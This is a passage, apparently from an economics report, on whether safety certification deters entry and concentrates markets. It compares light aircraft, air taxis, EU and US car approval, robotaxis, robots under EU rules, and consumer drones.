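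The lack of type certification explains only part of this. Amateurs build kit-built aircraft, and many accidents happen during early flights or soon after a new owner takes over. Light-sport aircraft are a fairer test of how self-certification affects safety. The FAA found that they had a lower accident rate than kit-built aircraft, and cited this to justify expanding the category. That comparison does not show whether they are as safe as type-certified aircraft of the same size.

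#### The effect of lawsuits

Certification did not cause the collapse of American light aircraft manufacturing in the 1980s. US makers delivered 17,811 general aviation aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Their most popular models were already certified, so the cost of certification could not have driven those models out of production.

Manufacturers blamed lawsuits for the decline in deliveries. The industry's annual liability costs rose to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s, or about $100,000 for each new aircraft. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986. In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft and parts more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production, as it had promised. By 2000, American deliveries had roughly tripled, though they were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure. Expensive fuel, high interest rates and a large supply of used aircraft had also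 contributed to the decline, and a strong economy contributed to the recovery.

Liability weighs more on established makers than on entrants, because an established maker can face lawsuits over thousands of old aircraft, while an entrant has none in service. Certification, however, favors firms that already have designs. Cirrus, which began as a kit maker, obtained its first type certificate in 1998, before any major relaxation of the certification rules, and later outsold Cessna in piston aircraft. An entrant could therefore succeed under full certification, but this case does not show how many others gave up.

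Comparing kit-built with type-certified aircraft would mix the effects of certification and liability, because an amateur builder takes on part of the responsibility that a manufacturer would normally bear. Makers of light-sport and type-certified aircraft both sell finished products and can be sued over them, so comparing these two groups gives better evidence about certification.

#### Two reforms

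The FAA rewrote Part 23, its certification rules for smaller aeroplanes, effective August 2017. The old rules often prescribed how to build a part, while the new ones set safety goals and let manufacturers show compliance using industry standards accepted by the FAA. An earlier committee of regulators and manufacturers had aimed to double safety while halving the cost of certification.

The reform has not visibly transformed the market. Worldwide deliveries of piston aeroplanes rose from about 1,100 in 2017 to almost 1,800 in 2024, but demand for pilot training also grew. The best-selling models still include the Cessna 172, first certified in 1955, and the Cirrus SR22, from 2000. Clearer rules may have made new equipment cheaper to approve without changing the other reasons few firms develop new aeroplanes. The reform is also a weaker test of certification's effect than the creation of the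 light-sport category, because the FAA made certification more flexible but still required it.

MOSAIC, a 2025 rule, made a more radical change by widening that category. It removed the weight limit of 1,320 pounds for most aircraft, and allows aeroplanes with up to four seats and speeds of up to 250 knots. A limit on stalling speed still excludes aircraft that have to land very fast. The new rules for aircraft took effect in July 2026, so it is too early to measure their effect on entry or accidents.

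MOSAIC may allow a much better test than earlier reforms. A company can now self-certify a four-seater that would previously have needed a type certificate. Researchers could compare entry into this market with entry into the market for slightly larger aircraft that still need a type certificate. They would have to allow for new customers, because MOSAIC also lets holders of a sport pilot licence fly more kinds of aircraft.

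### Electric air taxis

Companies developing electric air taxis must certify their aircraft while still proving the technology. Most of these aircraft take off vertically like a helicopter, then rely on wings for forward flight. In 2022, the FAA changed course and decided to certify winged designs such as Joby's as a special class instead of under Part 23. Such uncertainty can deter an entrant more than a predictable fee.

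Joby Aviation, the American company closest to certification, agreed on its original certification basis with the FAA in 2020. In *Joby Begins Power-On Testing of First Conforming Aircraft* (November 2025), the company still expected the flight tests for the final stage of certification to take place in 2026. A year later, it expected to train FAA pilots and do more of its own flight testing in the first half of 2027, before the official flight tests could begin. The aviation journalist Matt Ryan adds in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027* (2026) that Joby has not given a date for its type certificate.

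Published accounts of Joby's progress differ. AIN (2026) reported that by the end of July Joby had finished four of its five certification stages and 20 percent of its share of the fifth. Moadel (2026) reported that in late October Joby had completed 83 percent of its work on the fourth stage, and the FAA 78 percent. Joby appears to be working on the fourth and fifth stages at once, so AIN probably overstated how much was finished.

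While waiting for certification, Joby lost $212 million in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to use about $400 million in cash over the second half of the year. At that rate, it would use roughly $800 million a year, and the $2.2 billion it held at the end of September would last less than three years. This spending covers manufacturing and other businesses as well as certification.

Its rival Archer Aviation lost $274.6 million in the same quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026). Archer has FAA permission for piloted demonstrations from a runway, but as of early November it had not completed a piloted transition from vertical to winged flight, which it hoped to do by the end of the year. An air taxi that cannot yet make that transition with a pilot on board would not be ready for customers under any safety rule.

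Archer is also buying three businesses from Boeing, including the drone maker Insitu and Wisk, which has been developing a pilotless air taxi. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Insitu should bring in over $200 million a year, which Archer wants to use to offset its air taxi spending. Boeing will become Archer's largest shareholder, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation* (2026). Long development periods can therefore concentrate an industry before anyone has a product to sell, by pushing entrants to merge or seek money from incumbents.

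Two other companies, Germany's Lilium and Volocopter, ran out of money before certification and filed for insolvency in late 2024. Lilium had spent more than €1 billion without flying its full-size jet with people on board. Volocopter had flown piloted aircraft and was much closer to certification. New owners later bought Volocopter's business, and Archer bought Lilium's patents. Faster certification might have saved Volocopter, but Lilium still had more basic work to do.

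In 2023, China certified a two-seat pilotless aircraft made by the Chinese company EHang, but EHang still lacks a large passenger business. Moadel reports that EHang withdrew its revenue forecast in August 2026, after an accident involving a piloted aircraft made Chinese regulators more cautious about passenger flights. EHang still needed further permissions after receiving its type certificate, and the certificate did not protect it from a loss of confidence in the industry.

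Certification may now be the main obstacle to Joby carrying paying passengers. For Archer and Lilium, unfinished technology mattered at least as much. Investors must keep funding a company through both development and certification, so a delay in either can bankrupt it even if its aircraft would eventually have been certified.

### Where aviation is a useful guide

Aviation offers good evidence that a certificate is not enough to make an entrant successful. Bombardier got its jet certified and still lost control of the program. The evidence that certification keeps out firms that would otherwise succeed is strongest for small aircraft, where self-certification attracted many makers to a modest market. Even there, nobody has yet separated the effect of the rules from the effect of the aircraft being simpler.

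No country lets companies sell airliners without certification, so there is no uncertified market to use as a comparison. Creating one would be unacceptable because it could lead to avoidable crashes, and the few attempts to enter the existing market differ too much in technology, funding and customers to serve as a substitute. The airliner duopoly is therefore a poor basis for predicting how certification would affect warehouse robots, which need far less capital and can reach the market much sooner. The four-seat aircraft that makers can now certify themselves should eventually provide a closer comparison.

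## Approval of conventional cars in Europe and the United States

Cars, unlike airliners, need a regulator's safety approval in some markets but not in others. The European Union requires type-approval before a car can be sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Americans buy about 16 million cars and light trucks a year without a safety regulator having approved them. Many of the same companies sell in both markets, so the two can be used to compare certification with self-certification, although tariffs and demand for electric cars also differ.

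### Two routes to the showroom

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), adopted after the diesel emissions scandal, sets out the European procedure:

1. The maker applies to one authority in one member state and describes the car in detail. If that authority refuses, the maker can't submit the same type in another country.
2. Laboratories designated by the authority, called technical services, test representative vehicles. The maker can ask to replace some physical tests with simulations.
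3. The authority checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the approved type.
4. The authority grants an approval that is valid throughout the EU. The maker then issues a certificate of conformity for each car, and the authority continues to check samples.

The maker pays the authority's fees. The maker can reuse approvals that its suppliers hold for components such as headlamps, which helps an entrant that buys most of its parts.

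In the United States, the maker certifies that each car meets the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve cars, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. The official test procedures govern the agency's tests (NHTSA, 2020), so a maker can base its certification on other evidence. If a car turns out to be defective or to violate a standard, the maker must notify NHTSA and the owners and provide a remedy.

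Self-certification covers only safety. The Environmental Protection Agency must certify a new car's emissions before sale, so an American entrant also has to wait for a regulator.

The two systems also treat changes to a model differently. In the United States, the maker decides whether a modified car still complies. In Europe, the maker must tell the authority about any change to the details in its approval file. If the change needs no new tests, the authority revises the file. If it needs new tests, such as a repeat of the brake test for a heavier battery, the authority extends the approval. If the change is too large for an extension, the maker needs a new approval.

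Established car makers gain less from old approvals than established aircraft makers do. When a new requirement becomes mandatory for all new cars, a design that doesn't meet it loses its EU approval, though countries can let makers sell leftover stock for up to a year. A car maker therefore can't keep following decades-old rules the way Boeing could for parts of the 737.

Neither the EU nor the manufacturers publish the cost of a typical approval. The nearest official figure is the European Commission's estimate, reported in Table.Media's *Automotive Omnibus* (2025), that a package of simpler vehicle rules would save €709 million a year. That is a little over €60 for each of the roughly 11 million new cars, but the true saving per car would be smaller because the package also covers heavy vehicles (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The estimate also covers only what the EU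 could save, rather than the total cost of approval.

### Concentration and entry

The shares below come from *New car registrations* (2026), by the European car makers' association ACEA, and *USA* (2026), by MarkLines. The American figures combine brands with the same owner.

| EU, January–May 2026 | Share | Squared | US, January 2026 | Share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 26.7% | 713 | General Motors | 17.3% | 299 |
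| Stellantis | 16.7% | 279 | Toyota | 16.0% | 256 |
| Renault | 10.2% | 104 | Ford | 11.6% | 135 |
| Toyota | 7.1% | 50 | Hyundai and Kia | 11.3% | 129 |
| Hyundai and Kia | 7.0% | 49 | Honda | 8.9% | 80 |
| All others | 32.3% | 105 | All others | 34.8% | 160 |
| **HHI** | | **1,300** | | | **1,059** |

The European market, which requires type-approval, is more concentrated, as the critics would predict, but both markets are well below the 1,800-point threshold for high concentration. The American figure covers a single month, though sales for all of 2025 give almost the same result. It also includes pickup trucks, whereas the European figure covers only cars.

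Volkswagen accounts for more than half of the EU index. The company grew partly by buying other manufacturers, including Audi, Seat, Škoda and Porsche. If these were still separate companies with the same sales, the EU index would be about 780. Approval costs may have encouraged such mergers, but sharing engineering and factories was probably a much stronger reason. Adding Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Iceland to the EU market also lowers the index, to about 1,210.

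Europe also has more groups with at least 1 percent of the market, sixteen compared with thirteen in the United States. The EU's index was about 1,360 a year earlier, and it has probably continued to fall. The Brussels Times' *Europe's car market grew by 5.4% over the past 10 months* (2026) gives January to October shares of 26.1 percent for Volkswagen, 15.6 percent for Stellantis and 10.3 percent for Renault. These three shares add 65 points less to the index than the same groups' shares in the table.

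Newcomers are the main reason. Tesla and four Chinese groups (SAIC, BYD, Chery and Leapmotor) almost doubled their combined share of the EU market in a year, from 4.4 to 8.3 percent. In the United States, Tesla, Rivian and Lucid held a combined 4.3 percent of the market in January 2026, and Tesla had almost all of it. Cox Automotive (2026) estimated that Tesla's American sales fell by 14.6 percent in the first half of the year.

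If the need for approval were the main obstacle to entry, the newcomers should have done better in the United States.

### What else differs between the markets

Tariffs explain much of the difference. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent, and in January 2025 it adopted security rules that restrict Chinese connected cars starting with the 2027 model year. MarkLines lists no Chinese brand among American sales, although the Chinese group Geely owns Volvo and Polestar. In spring 2025 the United States also imposed a 25 percent tariff on imported vehicles (Best Selling Cars Blog, *USA Full Year 2025*, 2026), and it later reduced the tariff for some countries.

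The EU's barriers are lower than those of the United States. Its tariffs on Chinese electric cars reach 45 percent but do not apply to hybrids, according to *欧洲车市10月变局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. One in three plug-in hybrids sold in Europe is now Chinese. Six Chinese groups, including Geely, took 14.8 percent of registrations in the EU, Britain and the EFTA countries in October 2026, up from 9 percent a year earlier.

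Emissions policy also favours newcomers in Europe, because most of them specialise in electric cars and plug-in hybrids. The EU's carbon dioxide limits push all manufacturers to sell electric cars, which made up 23.4 percent of the market from January to October 2026. In the United States, the electric share was 6.2 percent in August, down from 10.1 percent a year earlier, when buyers could still claim a federal tax credit (Manzi 2026, *Market Beat*).

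Europe and the United States are harder to compare because large car makers sell worldwide. Toyota can spread the cost of developing an engine over sales on every continent, so the number of large manufacturers depends more on world demand than on one region's rules. The United States is also an imperfect control group. If European approval kept a firm out of the EU, that firm would have fewer sales over which to spread its development costs, and might fail in America as well.

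Neither region has changed its basic system recently, so no before-and-after comparison can correct for these differences. The gap of about 240 points between the two indices is therefore poor evidence that approval concentrates the market. The growth of the newcomers is more informative because it shows that approval did not stop them, though not how many others would have entered the market without the approval requirement.

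### Approval beside the other costs of entry

A newcomer to the mass market has to pay for engineering, a factory and a way to sell and repair its cars. In 2010 Tesla borrowed $465 million from the US Department of Energy, mostly to develop and build its Model S. If a new car maker spends €1 billion before its first sale, and EU approval adds €20 million for prototypes, tests, paperwork and delay, n + 1 falls by only 1 percent in the free-entry model.

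Even €20 million would overstate the difference in cost between the two systems if most of it paid for tests. An American maker also needs evidence that its car meets the safety standards, and most makers would crash prototypes anyway to prepare for the independent crash-test ratings that buyers look up. Type-approval mainly adds the authority's fees, paperwork and any waiting time.

For Chinese electric cars, the tariff is a much larger cost. A 45 percent tariff on 10,000 cars a year, each with a customs value of €20,000, comes to €90 million. Manufacturers can avoid it by making the cars in Europe, but they need a factory there. BYD chose to build one in Hungary, while Chery shares a former Nissan plant in Barcelona with a Spanish partner.

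Distribution is also expensive. Leapmotor sells through a joint venture with Stellantis, which gives it access to an incumbent's dealers. Tesla opened its own shops, but many American states restrict direct sales by manufacturers. Those state laws, which don't concern safety, may hinder an entrant more than the federal safety rules do.

The American start-up Fisker obtained European approval for its electric SUV without needing the rules relaxed, and it paid a contractor to build the car, so it did not need its own factory. It went bankrupt in 2024 after software faults and weak sales. Approval did not ensure commercial success for Fisker or for Bombardier's CSeries jet.

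The Chinese groups BYD, SAIC and Chery are not typical entrants, however, because each sold large numbers of cars at home before expanding in Europe and so could afford approval. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a start-up with one model would fare. For a workshop that spends €20 million on a sports car, an approval costing €5 million would lower n + 1 by 11 percent.

### Routes for small producers

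Both the EU and the United States have easier rules for low volumes:

| Route | Limit | What the maker gains |
|---|---|---|
| EU small series | 1,500 cars of one type a year across the EU | Fewer technical requirements |
| National small series | 250 cars of one type a year in each country | The country can substitute its own requirements |
| Individual approval | Each car needs its own approval | No destructive tests |
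| US hardship exemption | Makers of up to 10,000 vehicles a year, for up to three years | Temporary relief from particular safety standards |
| US replica exemption | 325 replicas a year, for makers of up to 5,000 vehicles worldwide | Relief from the standards for whole vehicles |

An annex to *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* sets the European limits. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1229/2012* (2012), the EU simplified its requirements so that small-series makers could keep access to its whole market. A national approval is valid only in the country that grants it, but other member states must accept it unless they have good reason to think its requirements are not equivalent to theirs. If all 27 member states accepted it, a firm could in theory sell 6,750 cars a year by this route, more than the EU-wide route allows. Individual approval suits one-off cars, but repeating the procedure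 for every car would be impractical for a firm that makes hundreds.

The American replica exemption is narrower. Congress created it in 2015 for newly built cars that look like models at least 25 years old, and NHTSA did not put it into effect until 2022. These replicas don't have to pass modern crash tests, but they must still meet equipment standards, their engines must meet emissions rules, and their makers remain responsible for recalls.

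The United States needed these exemptions even though it does not require safety approval before sale. Without them, a workshop that builds 50 cars a year would have to meet the same crash standards as General Motors. Much of the burden on small car makers therefore comes from the standards, and would remain if Europe switched to self-certification.

Published sales figures do not count small-series cars separately, but they show that take-up is low. All the makers that ACEA does not list individually, including the fast-growing Chinese firm Xpeng, together hold about 1.8 percent of the EU market, and the equivalent group in the United States holds 0.1 percent. These approval routes can still matter to the firms that use them, since specialist cars are a small market anyway.

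A cap can also discourage growth. Suppose a firm sells 1,500 cars a year under the EU limit and earns €5,000 on each before fixed costs. If full approval, including the necessary redesign, would cost another €2 million a year, the firm would need to sell 400 more cars a year to cover it. If demand were 1,700 cars, the firm would do better to stay at 1,500 and raise its prices or keep a waiting list.

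The EU limit applies to each type, so the firm could launch a second model instead. It cannot just rename the first one, because authorities must reject an application for a type that is not really new. Developing a different car may cost more than expanding production of a successful one. The American hardship exemption depends on the firm's total output, so a second model does not help there. A replica maker that reaches 325 sales faces the hardest limit, because an old design reworked to meet modern standards may no longer look like the original.

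Britain made this jump smaller for its own market. At the end of 2022, it added a "medium series" tier to its version of the regulation, between small series and full approval.

Evidence from the car market mainly weakens the critics' second premise, that certification costs deter entrants, at least where entrants already need enough money for mass production. The premise remains plausible for specialist makers, whose approval costs are large relative to the rest of their budget. But even if they could certify their own cars, they would still struggle to meet the safety standards.

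## Automated vehicles, robots and drones

No set of tests can cover every situation that driving software may encounter, so regulators of automated vehicles ask for a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its vehicle will not hit cyclists at junctions, argue that its sensors detect them early enough in any permitted weather, and support this with track tests and simulations.

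### Approval in the EU and Britain

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out a five-part assessment of automated driving systems:

1. *Scenarios.* The developer works out which traffic situations the vehicle could meet where it is designed to drive. The regulation prescribes some of them. At up to 60 km/h, for example, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who walks into its path in plain view. If something hid the pedestrian, it must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.
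2. *Safety case and audit.* The authority makes spot checks on the argument that the vehicle is no riskier than one with a human driver. It also audits the company's safety management, and the resulting certificate lasts three years at most.
3. *Physical tests.* The authority or its technical service tests the vehicle in the most relevant scenarios.
4. *Simulation.* The developer must show that its simulator agrees with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests in part 3.
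5. *Reporting.* The developer collects data on vehicles in use and reports safety problems.

The second part favours established developers over newcomers, much as the quality-system audit does in the EU's certification of medical devices.

The EU also caps registrations of each type of driverless vehicle at 1,500 a year, under its small-series approval rules. If a company spent €1 billion on development and registered 1,500 vehicles a year for five years, it would have to recover about €133,000 per vehicle. A company with a large market elsewhere can spread that cost over more vehicles, so the cap probably hurts European start-ups more than Waymo, Alphabet's American robotaxi company.

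The European Commission (2026) itself called the cap the biggest remaining barrier to highly automated vehicles. It had told the European Parliament (2025) that it planned to lift the cap for automated valet parking in 2025 and for other uses by 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap for valet parking in March 2026 but kept it for robotaxis.

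In June 2026 a UN forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, one of which may make approval cheaper. Under UN Regulation 185, which is for places that require type-approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, one approval will be valid in all participating countries (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and is not binding in a country until that country writes it into law.

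Both require the vehicle to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to GlobalAutoRegs, they rely more on the safety case, audits and monitoring than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This allows unusual designs, but developers cannot be sure in advance how much evidence will be enough. In the free-entry model, this kind of uncertainty deterred more firms than the certificate's price did.

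Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle first needs type-approval, then government authorisation to drive itself, and regulators supervise it in use, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Act also makes a company answerable for each authorised vehicle and requires that company to be in good financial standing. A start-up could find this harder to show than the safety of its software. The full system is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

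### American rules and the California permits

The United States requires no federal safety approval for automated driving, just as it requires none for conventional cars. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that the federal regulator NHTSA, in a ruling on the Amazon subsidiary Zoox, acknowledged that its authority over automated vehicles is limited.

Zoox needed that ruling because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and some American standards assume that a car has a driver. The exemption covers eight standards, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026). It lasts until July 2028 and allows 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox had 105 when it received the exemption, so the cap does not yet restrict it. Waymo avoided needing an exemption by fitting its equipment to ordinary cars.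 The federal rules therefore burden firms whose vehicles have unusual designs, even though no federal agency checks how well the software drives.

NHTSA is rewriting the standards so that such exemptions may become unnecessary. Congress is considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would introduce safety cases. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a version that would stop states from banning the sale of an automated vehicle if its maker had developed a safety case. But Smart Cities Dive reports that a safety advocate told Congress the draft did not require makers to submit their safety cases routinely. If so, makers would still certify their own vehicles, though with more documentation. As of June 2026, the House committee responsible for vehicle design had left major provisions on automated vehicles out of the transport legislation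 it passed, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

States decide whether a robotaxi service can operate, and California is among the strictest. A company needs permits from the state's motor vehicle department to test and deploy driverless cars, and another from the state's utilities commission to charge fares. In August 2026 Waymo was the only company that could charge for driverless rides there, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). Zoox could carry passengers only for free. Tesla's service used human drivers and the kind of permit a limousine company holds.

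California's market for paid driverless rides therefore has an HHI of 10,000. Road to Autonomy, which sells market intelligence, concludes that "he who holds the permits holds the power". But Waymo may hold the permits because its technology was ready first, and Tesla can afford to apply for them. The relevant market is also unclear, since a passenger can usually take an Uber with a human driver instead.

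Texas, a rough comparison, requires much less before launch. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports that Tesla was running fully driverless robotaxis in Austin, Houston and Dallas by June 2026. Waymo also operates in Texas. Lighter rules seem to have let a second company in sooner, but Tesla is one of the largest car makers in America, so its entry is weak evidence of how the rules affect start-ups.

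California's ban on fares during pilots may burden a small firm more than the paperwork does. In June, Waymo's 3,500 vehicles provided over 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 20 per vehicle per day. The revenue figures in Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* imply around $14 a ride. A start-up with 100 equally busy vehicles would lose about $10 million in fares for each year it had to carry passengers for free, which would be a negligible amount for Alphabet or Amazon.

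### Does the evidence requirement favour the largest fleet?

The EU regulation suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. If an authority required a developer to prove this using only driving data, its fleet would need to drive about 30 million hours without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is below the target. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 600 million miles.

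By late November 2026 Waymo was driving 6 million driverless miles a week, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch, and had a fleet of about 4,500. At that rate Waymo would need just under two years. At the same mileage per vehicle, Zoox's 105 vehicles would need 82 years, and a company that registered 1,500 vehicles at the start of each year, the most the EU allows for one type, would need about three.

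A mileage requirement like this would protect the leader from almost any entrant. It would also be hard to apply, because after each major software update it would be unclear whether the old miles still count.

The EU does not require it, however. The regulation calls the target "indicative" and lets developers use other measures. An authority could look at less serious crashes, which happen more often and provide evidence sooner. If it chose a type of crash 50 times as common as fatal ones and scaled the target to match, Zoox's fleet would need about 20 months to gather enough evidence. Developers can also stage rare situations on a track or in a simulator. How much certification favours large fleets will therefore depend on how much road evidence authorities expect in practice.

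A large fleet would be an advantage even without certification, since Waymo can improve its software using the unusual events its cars encounter. Certification could reduce that advantage if authorities turned the incident reports they receive into test scenarios that every developer could use. Waymo would probably object to giving away data it had paid to collect.

### Who left the robotaxi market

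Cruise, owned by General Motors, was once Waymo's main American rival. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and suspended its permits, and Cruise took its fleet off the roads. Fortune (2024) attributes the withdrawal to the company's handling of the accident. By May 2024 Cruise had resumed driving in some markets with safety drivers.

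General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. The suspension hurt Cruise, but it was a punishment for the company's conduct after an accident, and a liability system with strong enforcement could have led to something similar.

Two other large programmes ended without any such dispute. Uber handed its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, after Ford decided that profitable driverless cars were too far away.

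No developer publishes its approval costs. An approval cost of $100 million would be 1 percent of what General Motors spent on Cruise, and would lower n + 1 by half a percent in the free-entry model. Approval would have to cost $2.3 billion to lower n + 1 by 10 percent. So the fee and paperwork are unlikely to determine how many robotaxi companies survive. A long delay could, because a company the size of Cruise may spend over $1 billion a year while it waits for approval.

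The companies that remain mostly have rich owners or a large home market. An index cited by Axios ranked Waymo first in June 2026, followed by the Chinese companies Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide, with Tesla fifth. The Chinese companies have expanded in Europe, Asia and the Middle East through ride-hailing apps such as Uber, which spares them the cost of finding customers.

Regulators have acted against Waymo despite its lead. On 11 November 2026 California restricted it from driving on freeways, and within a week Waymo had suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide. It then filed recalls covering 4,488 vehicles.

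### When a robot needs a notified body

Robots are cheaper to develop than robotaxis, so certification could make more difference to who builds them. As in the earlier warehouse example, the route under the EU's Machinery Regulation depends on which part of the robot keeps people safe:

| Robot | What protects people | Likely route from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Welding arm in a cage | A switch that stops the arm when the door opens | Self-certification |
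| Warehouse robot that plans its route with machine learning | A conventional laser scanner that stops the robot | Self-certification |
| The same robot without the scanner | A self-evolving vision system that decides when to stop | Notified body |
| Humanoid working beside people | Possibly the learned software that keeps it upright | Unclear, perhaps a notified body |

A maker can therefore often avoid the notified body by adding a conventional safety system that overrides the AI. This is also sound engineering, because a scanner is much easier to test than a neural network. But it adds to the cost of every robot and may rule out designs whose main advantage is working close to people.

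The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" is also ambiguous. Most robot makers train a neural network, freeze it and install the same copy in every robot. If the phrase covers only systems that keep learning after sale, few robots will need a notified body for this reason, but many more will if it covers anything produced by machine learning. The question does not arise under the UN's automated driving rules, which are based on the assumption that vehicles do not learn on the road.

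Standards help makers that certify their own machines, because a machine that follows an EU-listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot and its second covers the finished installation. A robot arm sold on its own usually counts as an incomplete machine, so the company that installs it, often a small engineering firm, takes on the manufacturer's duties for the whole installation.

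The standard is poorly suited to humanoids. An industrial robot can usually be made safe by cutting its power, but a humanoid without power falls over, perhaps onto someone. In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. Until makers have such a standard, each must work out how to prove that its robot is safe. Large firms can more easily afford this work, and they can also send engineers to the committees that write the standards.

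The EU's AI Act originally added a second set of duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and the product needs a third-party check. The maker must then manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Amendments in 2026 removed this overlap for machinery, so robot makers now follow the Machinery Regulation, to which the European Commission can add requirements for AI. Cars and aircraft were already exempt from the second set of duties because their own approval laws are meant to incorporate the AI Act's requirements.

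#### The cost for a small robot maker

The best available cost estimates date from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system meet the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have it verified. A supporting study led by the think tank CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

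Suppose a firm spends €4 million developing a warehouse robot and sells 40 a year for five years at €50,000 each, for total sales of €10 million.

| | Firm with a quality system, low estimates | Firm without one, high estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and verification | €9,000 | €14,500 |
| Setting up a quality system | – | €330,000 |
| Maintaining it for five years | – | €357,000 |
| **Total** | **€9,000** | **€701,500** |
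| Share of sales | 0.1% | 7.0% |
| Fall in n + 1 in the free-entry model | 0.1% | 8% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the quality system. An established manufacturer probably has one already, so the critics' first two premises look stronger here than for robotaxis. The high total is close to an upper limit, though, because a maker can choose the design-examination route instead, and many industrial customers would insist on some kind of quality system anyway. Neither estimate includes delay or the cost of redesigning a robot that fails.

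### How DJI came to dominate consumer drones

Consumer drones are an example of a market that developed with very little certification. When the Chinese company DJI released its first Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone, in 2013, neither the United States nor the EU required a safety certificate for hobby drones, and start-ups could afford to try entering the market.

DJI nevertheless came to hold about 70 percent of the world market by common estimates. That share alone puts the HHI at 4,900 or more. The American start-up 3D Robotics stopped making consumer drones in 2016, after DJI cut its prices. GoPro launched its Karma drone that same year and recalled it within weeks because some units lost power in flight. Skydio, another American maker, left the consumer market in 2023 to focus on business and government customers.

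The usual explanations for DJI's success are its engineering, its access to suppliers in Shenzhen and how quickly it released better models. None of these depends on regulation. GoPro partly blamed a "hostile regulatory environment" in Europe and the United States when it left the market in 2018, but the rules it faced mostly concerned where and how people could fly, so they would have reduced demand for every maker's drones, including DJI's.

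DJI's dominance is good evidence that a market for embodied AI can become highly concentrated without certification, but it does not show that certification would have been harmless. A mandatory check might have slowed DJI's rapid releases and given rivals time to catch up, or it might have bankrupted those rivals sooner. The EU has since introduced safety classes for drones, some of which require assessment by a notified body. A dominant firm can easily afford such a check, and DJI received the first certificate for class C1 in 2022.

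The most serious threat to DJI has come from security policy. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving the radio equipment of new foreign-made drones, which keeps new DJI models out of the American market. A regulator with the power to approve products before sale can also block an incumbent's products for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Software updates and borrowed models

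Certification suits products that stay the same, but robots and automated vehicles receive new software throughout their service lives. Under the EU's automated driving regulation, software relevant to approval has an identification number, so authorities can tell which version a vehicle is running. If an update changes what the authority approved, the maker may need an extension of its approval.

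The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule. A change after sale, including a digital one, is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or a greater risk that calls for certain new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A warehouse that installs its own software on a robot could therefore become legally responsible for the robot's safety.

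Repeated checks affect competition in the same way as a fixed cost because what a firm pays for them does not grow with sales. Suppose the small robot maker releases three safety-related updates a year and pays €14,500 to have each one checked. That comes to €43,500 a year, or about €1,090 for each of the 40 robots it sells. A rival that sells 4,000 robots a year pays about €11 per robot for the same checks. The small firm may respond by updating less often, which would leave known faults in place for longer.

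Regulators can reduce this cost by approving a range of changes in advance. The FDA does this for some medical software. The maker describes its planned changes and how it will test them, and can then make them without a new application. The Machinery Regulation's exception for foreseen changes could work similarly, but inexperienced firms may find it hard to predict which changes they will need.

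Many robot makers adapt a general AI model from a company such as Google or Nvidia instead of training their own, but they still have to prove that the finished machine is safe. If the supplier replaces the model, the robot maker has to repeat its tests, even if it did not want the new version. It can avoid this by keeping the old model on the robot, if its licence allows, but then it misses improvements and security fixes.

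The EU's automated driving rules already deal with part of this problem. A manufacturer must make arrangements, such as contracts, to ensure that its suppliers follow proper safety procedures, and in March 2026 the Commission extended this duty to any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the system. A large car maker can demand test records and advance notice of changes, but a robotics start-up that is one of an AI company's thousands of customers probably cannot, so it may have to pay for retesting without controlling when it happens.

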